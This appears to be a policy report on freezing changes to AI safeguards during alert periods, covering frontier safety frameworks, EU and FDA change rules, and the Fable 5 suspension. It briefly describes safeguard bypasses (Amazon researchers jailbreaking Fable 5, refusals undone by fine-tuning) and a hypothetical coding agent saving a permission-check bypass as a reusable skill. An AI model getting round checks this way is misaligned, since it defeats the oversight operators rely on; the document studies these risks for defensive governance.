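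Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, the company regularly tests models for early signs that they are nearing one of these levels. If a model reaches a level for misuse, an internal body must accept a written safety argument before general release. Version 3.1 has since replaced version 3.0.

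The three companies' risk levels are not directly comparable. Nobody outside the companies can say whether a model that OpenAI rates Critical would reach the equivalent level at Google DeepMind, or how Anthropic would rate it. If a government tied a freeze to "the top level", it would be applying a different test to each developer.

### How OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later it was developing a much stronger model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an autonomous agent. Staff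 had to pause any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Many of these tasks were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went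 from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI responded to this second finding mainly by restricting customers. It opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. Accounts it judged to be higher-risk would meet more refusals, and a monitor could stop a task that looked unauthorized. Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable it had broadly deployed.

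The restrictions on development therefore began 25 days before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion, which came with a plan to release the model. This order makes sense for a capability level, which is meant to ensure that adequate safeguards are in place, as OpenAI believed they were. It would make little sense for an alert level, where a more serious finding should bring tighter limits.

Two more models rated Critical followed, with very different uses and availability. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying ChatGPT users and developers at half the price of the model it replaced, and suggested using it to enter invoices into accounting software. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on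 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

A freeze tied to the Critical level would have begun on 1 September and applied to each new model, and nothing in the framework would have ended it. It would not have been in force during the August attacks on American water systems, because Astra's grade did not depend on them.

### Alert scales outside AI

The American government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, released in 2016 with a presidential directive on responding to cyberattacks, rates incidents from 0 to 5. Officials place an incident at Level 3, "High", if it is likely to have a demonstrable effect on matters such as public health, national security or the economy. Level 5, "Emergency", covers imminent threats to large-scale infrastructure services, government stability or lives. Incidents at Level 3 or above count as significant, and federal agencies form a joint group to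 coordinate the response. The group dissolves when it is no longer needed.

The schema has a trigger, a consequence and an ending, but it grades incidents one at a time. The effects of the August attacks in any one town might have rated low, even though the whole campaign was more alarming. An alert level for AI would need a way to add up small incidents.

CAISO's restricted maintenance notices rate the risk of a period directly. The January 2025 notice was based on a forecast and had a stated end time. Other companies own the power lines and plants, so CAISO is somewhat independent of the work it restricts and does not have to consider its own convenience.

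No government or developer appears to use an alert level for AI, but developers have recently proposed ways to grade models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for all developers to share a set of thresholds and to prove their safeguards are adequate before going past one. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models whose risks they find unacceptable. Either plan could make capability levels easier to compare, but neither would alert the grid operator's vendor when one week is more dangerous than the last.

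The closest thing to an alert inside an AI company may be OpenAI's monitoring of its own models in training and testing. Detectors check for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies only to a single activity and does not protect customers facing a common threat.

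### Vague thresholds and self-grading

In OpenAI's definition of Critical, the words "many", "hardened" and "critical" leave a lot to judgment. The evidence that OpenAI published for Astra concerns browsers and an operating system. Two kinds of software could be considered too few to count as "many", or a model able to break them could be assumed able to break most others. OpenAI took the second, more cautious view, but a company under more pressure to release could have taken the first. One of OpenAI's thresholds for speeding up AI research is easier to check because it is numerical. It is met when a major improvement in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. But by the time anyone could confirm this, the acceleration would have been under way for months.

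Vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

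Every developer scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words like "severe" that nobody could measure. Most did not commit to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" instead. It was often unclear who made the final decision. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores reflect what companies had promised in writing by late 2025, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Anthropic's score predates its move to version 3.

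When a developer grades its own risk, the person who decides the grade also bears the consequences of a high one. OpenAI's leaders choose the committee that advises them and can overrule it. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, although under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment. This may only be loose drafting, but Stelling and colleagues criticized this kind of phrase.

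The developer should still be involved, partly because it has the model months before anyone else. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them, without waiting for a firm result, and an outside agency would have struggled to act as fast. A developer's own assessment can also go against its interests, as this one did by slowing work on OpenAI's next flagship. Outsiders can check these assessments too. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

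This defense of self-grading applies to models but not to alert levels. A developer has no special knowledge of whether hostile governments are attacking water plants, and it would have a commercial interest in not declaring a period in which it needs permission to change its product. An agency that sees attacks across many companies is better placed to set alert levels.

### Levels that change between versions

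A freeze that relies on a developer's published risk levels also assumes that those levels do not change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested how easily outsiders can follow changes to them. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its revisions, and then compared 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or what the developer must do when a model crosses that threshold.

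For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the pairs came with an account he could test this way, and they contained 392 material changes. Readers would not have learned this for 64 percent of the changes, including some that were mentioned only vaguely, for example in a statement that the developer had adjusted its procedural commitments. The accounts contained no hint of 30 percent of the changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

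Some of the changes altered the thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind had defined one level for AI research as a substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as a doubling. The later version refers only to acceleration over "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its levels. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, and two of those alterations were material. A regulator whose rule referred to "version 2" of a policy could not be sure which text that meant.

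Among changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to about 48 percent when the 173 commitments that developers added are included. Zhu's finding about visibility is more troubling for a freeze. By the stricter measure, accounts did not identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones. He does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose, and suggests that the people who write such accounts may just be proud of what they have added.

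The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with him about where to draw the line between vague and clear announcements, although the overall pattern held. Counting by document section instead of by individual commitment lowers the 64 percent to 49.

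California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European code of practice calls for a changelog. Zhu argues that both rules let a company explain its reasons without listing what changed, and he would require the list. A simpler protection for a freeze would be to write the threshold into the rule, or to specify which dated version of the text applies until the freeze ends.

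### False alarms and missing exits

An alert level could be too high or too low, and false alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. In an invented example, one week in 50 is dangerous, and the agency that declares alerts raises one in 90 percent of dangerous weeks and 5 percent of ordinary weeks. Over 50 weeks, it would raise an average of 0.9 correct alerts and 2.45 false ones (49 × 0.05), so nearly three-quarters of its alerts would be false.

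A false alert delays repairs for as long as the freeze lasts, with no crisis to justify the delay, and after several false alerts people may stop taking them seriously. A correct risk grade can also hold up repairs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. An agency could reduce these harms by starting with a provisional alert that has mild consequences, much as OpenAI took precautions after its "cannot rule out" finding, before the evidence was complete.

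Alerts can also be easier to raise than to lower. An official who lowers one too early takes the blame if an attack follows, while few people complain about an alert that stays up too long. The United States used a color-coded terrorism scale from 2002 to 2011 and never lowered it below yellow, the middle level. The alerts that replaced it have an end date.

There is a better reason for capability levels to stay raised, because a model does not lose an ability when outside conditions improve. OpenAI's framework has no procedure for lowering a level once it has applied. The company treats any single test result as a minimum, since better tools may later draw more out of the same model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework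 before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it while the old text still applied.

One clause in the framework does depend on outside events, but it relaxes the requirements. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must say so publicly, judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. Under an alert level, developers would instead be expected to take more care when the outside world becomes more dangerous.

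The scale below is an illustration that nobody has adopted. Its stated end time comes from CAISO and its grading by likely harm from the federal schema.

| Alert level | What would start it | Who would declare it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No current warning | Nobody | When an agency declares a higher level |
| Elevated | Confirmed attacks, or specific intelligence about them, on a sector that relies on AI systems | The national cybersecurity agency | After 14 days, unless the agency renews it and publishes new evidence |
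| Emergency | An attack that has disrupted an essential service, or is about to | The same agency, with a second body confirming within 48 hours | After 7 days, unless both bodies renew it |

With end dates, anyone who wants to keep the freeze going has to justify extending it. Attackers could wait for an alert to expire, so the agency would need the power to declare a new one at once. Developers could submit evidence, including signs of misuse that only they can see, but could not start or stop an alert. The freeze would cover only models at certain capability levels, for example those graded High or above.

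In August 2026, the grid operator's vendor would probably have been at the Elevated level if the agency treated electricity as a target along with water. Whether the vendor could have installed its new classifier that night would depend on which changes Elevated forbids.

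## Which changes each risk level would allow

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already sort changes to AI systems by their potential impact, but they do so to decide when a company must reassess a product, regardless of outside events.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU will have to assess it against the AI Act before release, and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines the term, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines the definition. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose series on the Act had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A modification is substantial if it comes after release, the company did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes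 the purpose for which the company assessed the system. Those requirements cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of substantial modifications. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its present customer. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change is not a substantial modification if the company determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation.

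The idea comes from EU law on ordinary products. Under the Commission's guide to that law, a changed product counts as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk. The company doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect, and a software update can count as maintenance if it does not affect compliance.

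It is unclear how this would apply to the vendor's classifier. CERRE lists replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds among the changes that might affect compliance, and wants official guidance to cover them. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. The swap would probably not be substantial if the vendor had stated in its first assessment that it would replace the classifier whenever attackers found a way around it, and had set limits on how the new one could behave. Otherwise the answer would depend on whether the swap "affected" compliance. That word covers improvement as well as damage, so the Act does not automatically exempt a change that makes a safeguard stricter.

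Even a change that clearly falls within the plan can cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores it was never tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Assessed separately, neither system would show a substantial modification.

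None of these duties has much effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the requirements for years by keeping an old design, or by arguing that its changes were not significant. The exemption gives companies an incentive not to change a system, but that incentive does not increase in periods of elevated risk.

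The Omnibus also makes an assistant like the grid operator's even less likely to count as high-risk in Europe. For electricity, the Act's high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in running the supply. The new definition of that term excludes systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The assistant therefore looks exempt, unless someone shows that a missing relay procedure could injure a worker. If it did count as high-risk, the vendor would assess it itself, because the Act requires outside assessment only for some of the biometric systems on its list.

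### Change plans that the FDA accepts in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones, but it reviews the plan. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized medical device normally has to apply again. Under an amendment Congress passed in 2022, the FDA can instead accept a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

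In its final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a change plan with three parts. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and states whether they will be automatic and whether every copy of the device will receive them. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance and release the update. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If an update fails the criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

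Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software shows medical staff without specialist training how to move the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. Its manufacturer could improve the software in the ways it had described to the FDA, but a plan generally cannot cover a new purpose, such as diagnosing heart disease from the images.

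The FDA illustrated the boundary with a hypothetical example in the 2019 discussion paper that first proposed such plans for AI. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to give fewer false alarms, which the plan allows without further review. The manufacturer then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. This might be very useful to doctors, but the manufacturer has to apply again because the plan did not include it.

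The 2022 law allows a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. Freezing those changes for a month would therefore do limited harm, since hospitals would still have a product that the FDA considers adequate. The vendor's old classifier was also adequate until attackers found wordings that got past it, so a plan for a classifier would have to account for attackers. It might let the vendor install a version trained on newly found attacks, provided that the new version still blocks everything on a fixed list of older attacks and still lets through a fixed set of engineers' questions.

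### Material changes to general-purpose models

The assistant runs on a large language model, and the EU has separate arrangements for such models. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, and a serious incident involving the model or a similar one. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version.

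This trigger depends more than the AI Act's test does on whether a change strengthens or weakens safeguards. Adding a filter usually strengthens a developer's case for the model's safety, so the developer would have nothing to correct, but removing one may take away part of that case.

The code binds the company that developed the model, which may not be the vendor. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety, since Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten examples.

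None of these rules gets stricter in a crisis. The code comes closest, since a serious incident can prompt a new assessment, but it does not limit other changes in the meantime. Article 46 of the AI Act loosens its requirements in exceptional circumstances. An authority may let a company put a high-risk system into service before its assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or the protection of infrastructure.

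### Two proposals for systems that update themselves

Some AI systems now rewrite their own instructions, notes and tools as they work, so a rule that covered only changes made by people would miss some. Two proposals from 2026 set conditions for accepting such updates. Neither uses alert levels, but the conditions in both could be used to decide which updates to allow during a freeze.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, study what happens when an unsafe change outlasts the task that produced it. In their main example, a program that writes code finds a way around a permission check. If the program does not save the method, the harm stays small. If it saves the method as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task and uses the skill again, developers may then train a new model on the results. Deleting the saved skill would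 no longer help, because the new model has learned the behavior.

They propose four controls:

- Modification boundaries fix which components the system may change. The coding program could propose new skills, for example, but could not edit its security tests or widen its own permissions.
- Checks before acceptance keep a proposed update apart from the live system while staff test it, including in combination with the components that will use it.
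- Separate authorization gives the decision to somebody other than the proposer. An update must not be able to alter or replace the authority that approves it.
- Traceable recovery records where each update came from, who checked it and what was later built on it, so that staff can find and repair everything that a bad update has reached.

Controls become stricter when an update affects more components, lasts longer or can spread further. Changes to shared components, the tests or the procedure for accepting updates need the strictest controls. This is a reason to control changes to logging more strictly than a change to one blocking score, since later investigations depend on the logs.

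Gong and colleagues also warn that updates that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and that a second checker adds little if it misses the same problems as the first. They discuss a grid controller that gets better at handling normal loads but worse at handling rare faults. Restoring the old controller would not reverse a blackout that had already begun to spread. Their paper is mainly a survey and does not test the four controls together.

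The second proposal turns the check before acceptance into arithmetic. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires every update to improve something without damaging anything on a protected list. Before testing begins, the organization chooses one or more targets and the smallest gain worth having, δ. It also lists the capabilities it wants to protect and sets the largest loss it will tolerate in each, ε. The update passes if

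change on at least one target ≥ δ, and change on every protected capability ≥ −ε

It must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on which tools it may use, and no gain can make up for failing one.

The changes in this formula are the true average effects, which nobody can observe. Lonkar replaces each with a cautious estimate, L, calculated from tests scored between 0 and 1:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

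The first term, d, is the average measured difference between the new version and the old one over n fresh test cases. The next term subtracts a margin for random error, which shrinks as n grows. The last two terms matter when the scoring might be biased, for example because another AI model does it. The organization compares this scorer with a more trusted one on m separate cases, and w is the average amount by which it overrates the update. A second margin allows for random error in that comparison. The accepted probabilities that each margin is too narrow are e and c. The organization lowers them with each update tested, so that the probability of ever passing an update that breaks the rule stays below a fixed total, such as 5 percent.

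Suppose the vendor's target is the share of known attack wordings that the classifier blocks, with δ at 5 percentage points. The protected capability is the share of engineers' legitimate questions that get through, with ε at 2 points. Whether the classifier blocked a request is not a matter of judgment, so the terms for biased scoring are zero. The vendor runs 10,000 cases of each kind with e at 0.005, which gives a margin of about 3.3 points. The new classifier blocks 15 points more of the attacks, so the cautious estimate is a gain of 11.7 points, which easily passes. It lets through 0.5 points fewer of the engineers' questions, so the cautious estimate is a loss of 3.8 points, which exceeds the 2-point limit, and the update fails. With the same measured loss, the vendor would need about 47,000 legitimate questions to show that the true loss is within the limit.

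The organization measures targets against the version now in use, and protected capabilities against a fixed earlier version. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass a limit of 2 while losing 15 points in total. Measured against the fixed version, the second update would fail because the total loss would be 3 points. Ferrario and Hatherley compare with the first deployment for a similar reason. Lonkar allows the organization to replace the fixed version, but only after a test that limits the further loss. The organization can then add up these limits to find how far the system might have declined since the beginning.

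Lonkar, an independent researcher, tested the rule only in a simulation. In one set of 3,000 simulated campaigns, the scorer was heavily biased in favor of updates. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of them without the correction for bias, and in none with it. But when the cases used to measure the bias did not resemble those in the real test, harmful updates passed in all 3,000 campaigns. This problem could recur in a crisis, when attackers change their wordings from day to day and last month's test cases may no longer represent the inputs the classifier will receive.

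The amount of testing required is also a problem. In an example with three measures, where an update's true effect clears the limit by 10 points, the first update needs almost 85,000 cases for each measure, and the hundredth needs about 232,000. Four-fifths of these are for checking the scorer. Software can run a classifier on that many requests quickly, but people cannot judge that many answers overnight. Stricter limits require many more cases, because the number grows with the square of the precision. If an alert halved the permitted loss, a harmless update would need four times as many cases to pass. Lonkar's formulas are deliberately conservative, and other statistical methods might need fewer cases.

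An average score can also obscure a rare but disastrous failure. If a classifier starts refusing one question in 10,000, its score barely changes, even if that question is how to isolate a burning relay. Lonkar recommends separate absolute requirements for such cases. The vendor could keep a short list of questions that the assistant must always answer.

### Why "tighten but never loosen" is not enough

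A much simpler rule would let developers make safeguards stricter during an alert, but not weaker. A developer could apply it in minutes, and it would have caught an employee who quietly switched off a filter. However, a stricter safeguard can do harm, and it may be unclear in advance whether a change will make a safeguard stricter.

In an invented example, the grid operator's engineers send the assistant 2,000 legitimate questions a day, and someone using a stolen account sends four hostile ones. Each day the classifier blocks two of the hostile questions and 10 of the legitimate ones. The vendor then lowers the blocking threshold, so that the classifier blocks all four hostile questions but also 60 legitimate ones. Because the change blocks 50 more legitimate questions to stop two more hostile ones, it is worthwhile only if letting a hostile question through does more than 25 times as much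 harm as blocking a legitimate one. On a quiet day that seems likely, since an engineer can look up the procedure by hand. During an attack both kinds of harm grow, and the engineer may not have time to look it up.

People who protect others from harm sometimes ask the same questions as people who intend it. A security team repairing a flaw needs to know how an attacker would use it. A doctor treating people exposed to a nerve agent may ask about doses and symptoms in much the same words as a poisoner. OpenAI expected its limits on Astra to block some work of this kind. If a rule forbade all loosening during an alert, a filter that had been tightened too far would keep blocking these professionals when they most needed help.

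How well a developer can predict whether a change will tighten or loosen a safeguard depends on the component. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.6, the classifier will block everything it blocked before, plus the requests that score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the developer knows without testing that the change tightens the safeguard. A replacement classifier may block some requests that the old one allowed and allow others that it blocked, and tests can find some of the newly allowed requests but not all.

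Retraining the model is even less predictable, as Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments showed. If a developer retrains its model to refuse more cyberattacks, a rule based on intentions would classify the change as a tightening, even though the developer can't be sure of the result.

A workable definition would therefore count a change as a tightening only if every request the system blocked before is certain to stay blocked. Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a request meets this definition. So does adding a second classifier beside the first, if either can block a request. Replacing a classifier or retraining a model does not meet it, even if the developer intends the change to make the system stricter.

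### An illustrative scale

The table below combines the three alert levels from the earlier illustration with six kinds of change. The table is also an illustration, and no government or developer has adopted it. "Free" means the vendor records the change but need not announce it. "Notify" means the vendor tells its customers and the responsible agency what will change before it takes effect. "Independent approval" means a reviewer outside the vendor must agree first. "Forbidden" changes wait until the alert ends, unless they qualify as emergency changes, which are repairs allowed under a special procedure because waiting would be more dangerous.

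| Change | Normal | Elevated | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to a version in service within the past 30 days | Free | Notify | Notify |
| Tightening: everything blocked before stays blocked | Free | Notify | Notify |
| Loosening: some requests blocked before will get through | Notify | Independent approval | Independent approval |
| Replacing a classifier | Notify | Independent approval | Independent approval |
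| Installing retrained weights | Notify | Independent approval | Forbidden |
| Disabling logs | Independent approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rules differ largely because some changes are easier to undo than others. The vendor can undo a new blocking score in minutes, and notified customers can quickly report problems, so notice is enough. Logs that are deleted or never recorded cannot be recovered, and an insider who wanted to hide something would start with them. Loosening is still allowed in an Emergency because defenders may need it, but the vendor cannot make that decision alone.

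Higher stakes alone do not favor a freeze, so only the row for retrained weights gets stricter between Elevated and Emergency. Side effects of retraining are the hardest to find in a hurry. A ban on installing retrained weights would also cause little delay if an Emergency lasts seven days, since careful retraining and testing would often take about that long and the vendor could continue both during the ban.

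The rollback row has a time limit because returning to an old version can weaken a safeguard, which is how xAI explained Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. If attackers already know how to get past the old version, returning to it should count as loosening.

When a change fits two rows, the stricter row would apply. If a change fits a pre-approved plan, a reviewer has already examined it, so "independent approval" could drop to "notify", but "forbidden" would still apply.

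On the night in August, the alert is at Elevated and the vendor wants to replace its classifier, which requires approval. It can, however, lower the old classifier's blocking score as soon as it notifies the grid operator. It does so, which stops some of the attackers' requests, but an hour later the operator's shift supervisor reports that engineers can no longer get answers about protective relays. Restoring the old score would be a rollback, but it also counts as a loosening because it would let through requests that the system now blocks, including some from the attackers. The reviewer must therefore agree first. The vendor might prefer to keep the new score and exempt a few engineers whose identities the operator has confirmed. That is also a loosening, but a much smaller one, so the reviewer could probably approve it sooner.

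Meanwhile, the reviewer tests the new classifier on recent attack wordings and on the operator's own past questions, checking that it improves on the attacks by at least a set amount and does worse on the questions by no more than a set amount. If the test set is too small to show this, the reviewer could approve the classifier for a few customers and watch what it blocks. The attacks have also filled the vendor's storage with records, and an employee suggests keeping them for two days instead of thirty. That would erase evidence that investigators may want, so at the Elevated level the vendor has to pay for more storage.

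If the vendor had agreed a change plan in the spring, it could have installed the new classifier that evening, as long as the classifier passed the plan's tests. The strongest reason to write such plans in calm periods is that the reviewer can do the slow work of choosing tests and limits before an attack, leaving only the testing to do during one. No plan can cover every kind of attack, so a vendor facing an unforeseen one would still have to wait for approval.

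### Relabeling changes to avoid review

A vendor that needs approval to replace a classifier, but not to tighten one, has a reason to describe a replacement as a tightening. It may do so honestly, because the staff who built the new classifier may be in a hurry and believe that it is stricter. The "flag flips" at Google came from the same incentive.

Under the AI Act, CERRE notes, companies can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. The more changes a company foresees there, the fewer it has to reassess later. A company might use a vague sentence about "periodic improvements to safety filters" to cover almost any change, and for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, no outside body reads the assessment before release. The FDA guards against this better because it examines the company's plan and expects it to describe specific changes and how each will be tested.

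A vendor could also split a large change into pieces that each look minor. Comparing every version with a fixed reference would catch much of this, since the pieces add up. Another defense is to classify changes by what was altered instead of by their purpose. Software can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, each classifier, the system prompt, the blocking scores and the list of permitted tools. A fingerprint changes if the file does, so a different fingerprint for a classifier means the vendor has changed that classifier, whatever it calls the work. Fingerprints don't show whether a change is dangerous.

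If changes are classified by component, a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt would produce a new fingerprint and might need the same review as a rewritten prompt. If reviewers received hundreds of such requests, they would probably start approving them unread, or the vendor would stop making small repairs. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers before anyone tests them, with wording changes at the bottom and changes to permissions or safety controls at the top. The tiers must be fixed in advance so that nobody can move a change to an easier tier after seeing a bad result.

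The tiers would still leave some decisions to judgment. The edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" was a wording change, so it would have fallen in the bottom tier unless someone had already classed a public chatbot's instructions as a safety control. A freeze should therefore come with a list that assigns each of the vendor's components to a tier, and the reviewer should agree to the list before an alert begins. Any component missing from the list would need approval to change, which gives the vendor a reason to make the list complete.

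## Urgent repairs during a freeze

Even a carefully written list of permitted changes can't cover every weakness found during a freeze. In June 2026, the US government restricted two new Anthropic models three days after their release, and lifted the restrictions after the company changed a safety component. No freeze applied at the time, but a freeze would have to allow changes like this one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

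Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks, and set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

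Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past these safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

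The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export license, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

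On 26 June, the department let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned the next day. The order lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19. Accounts differ on the number because some count to the withdrawal of the order and others to the return of the model.

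During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, which is good evidence about that technique but not about others. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

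The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the test results don't show why Fable 5 had to stay offline until the new ones were ready. Fox Business reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

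Lutnick also wrote, in a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and later models and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Two accounts of the dispute

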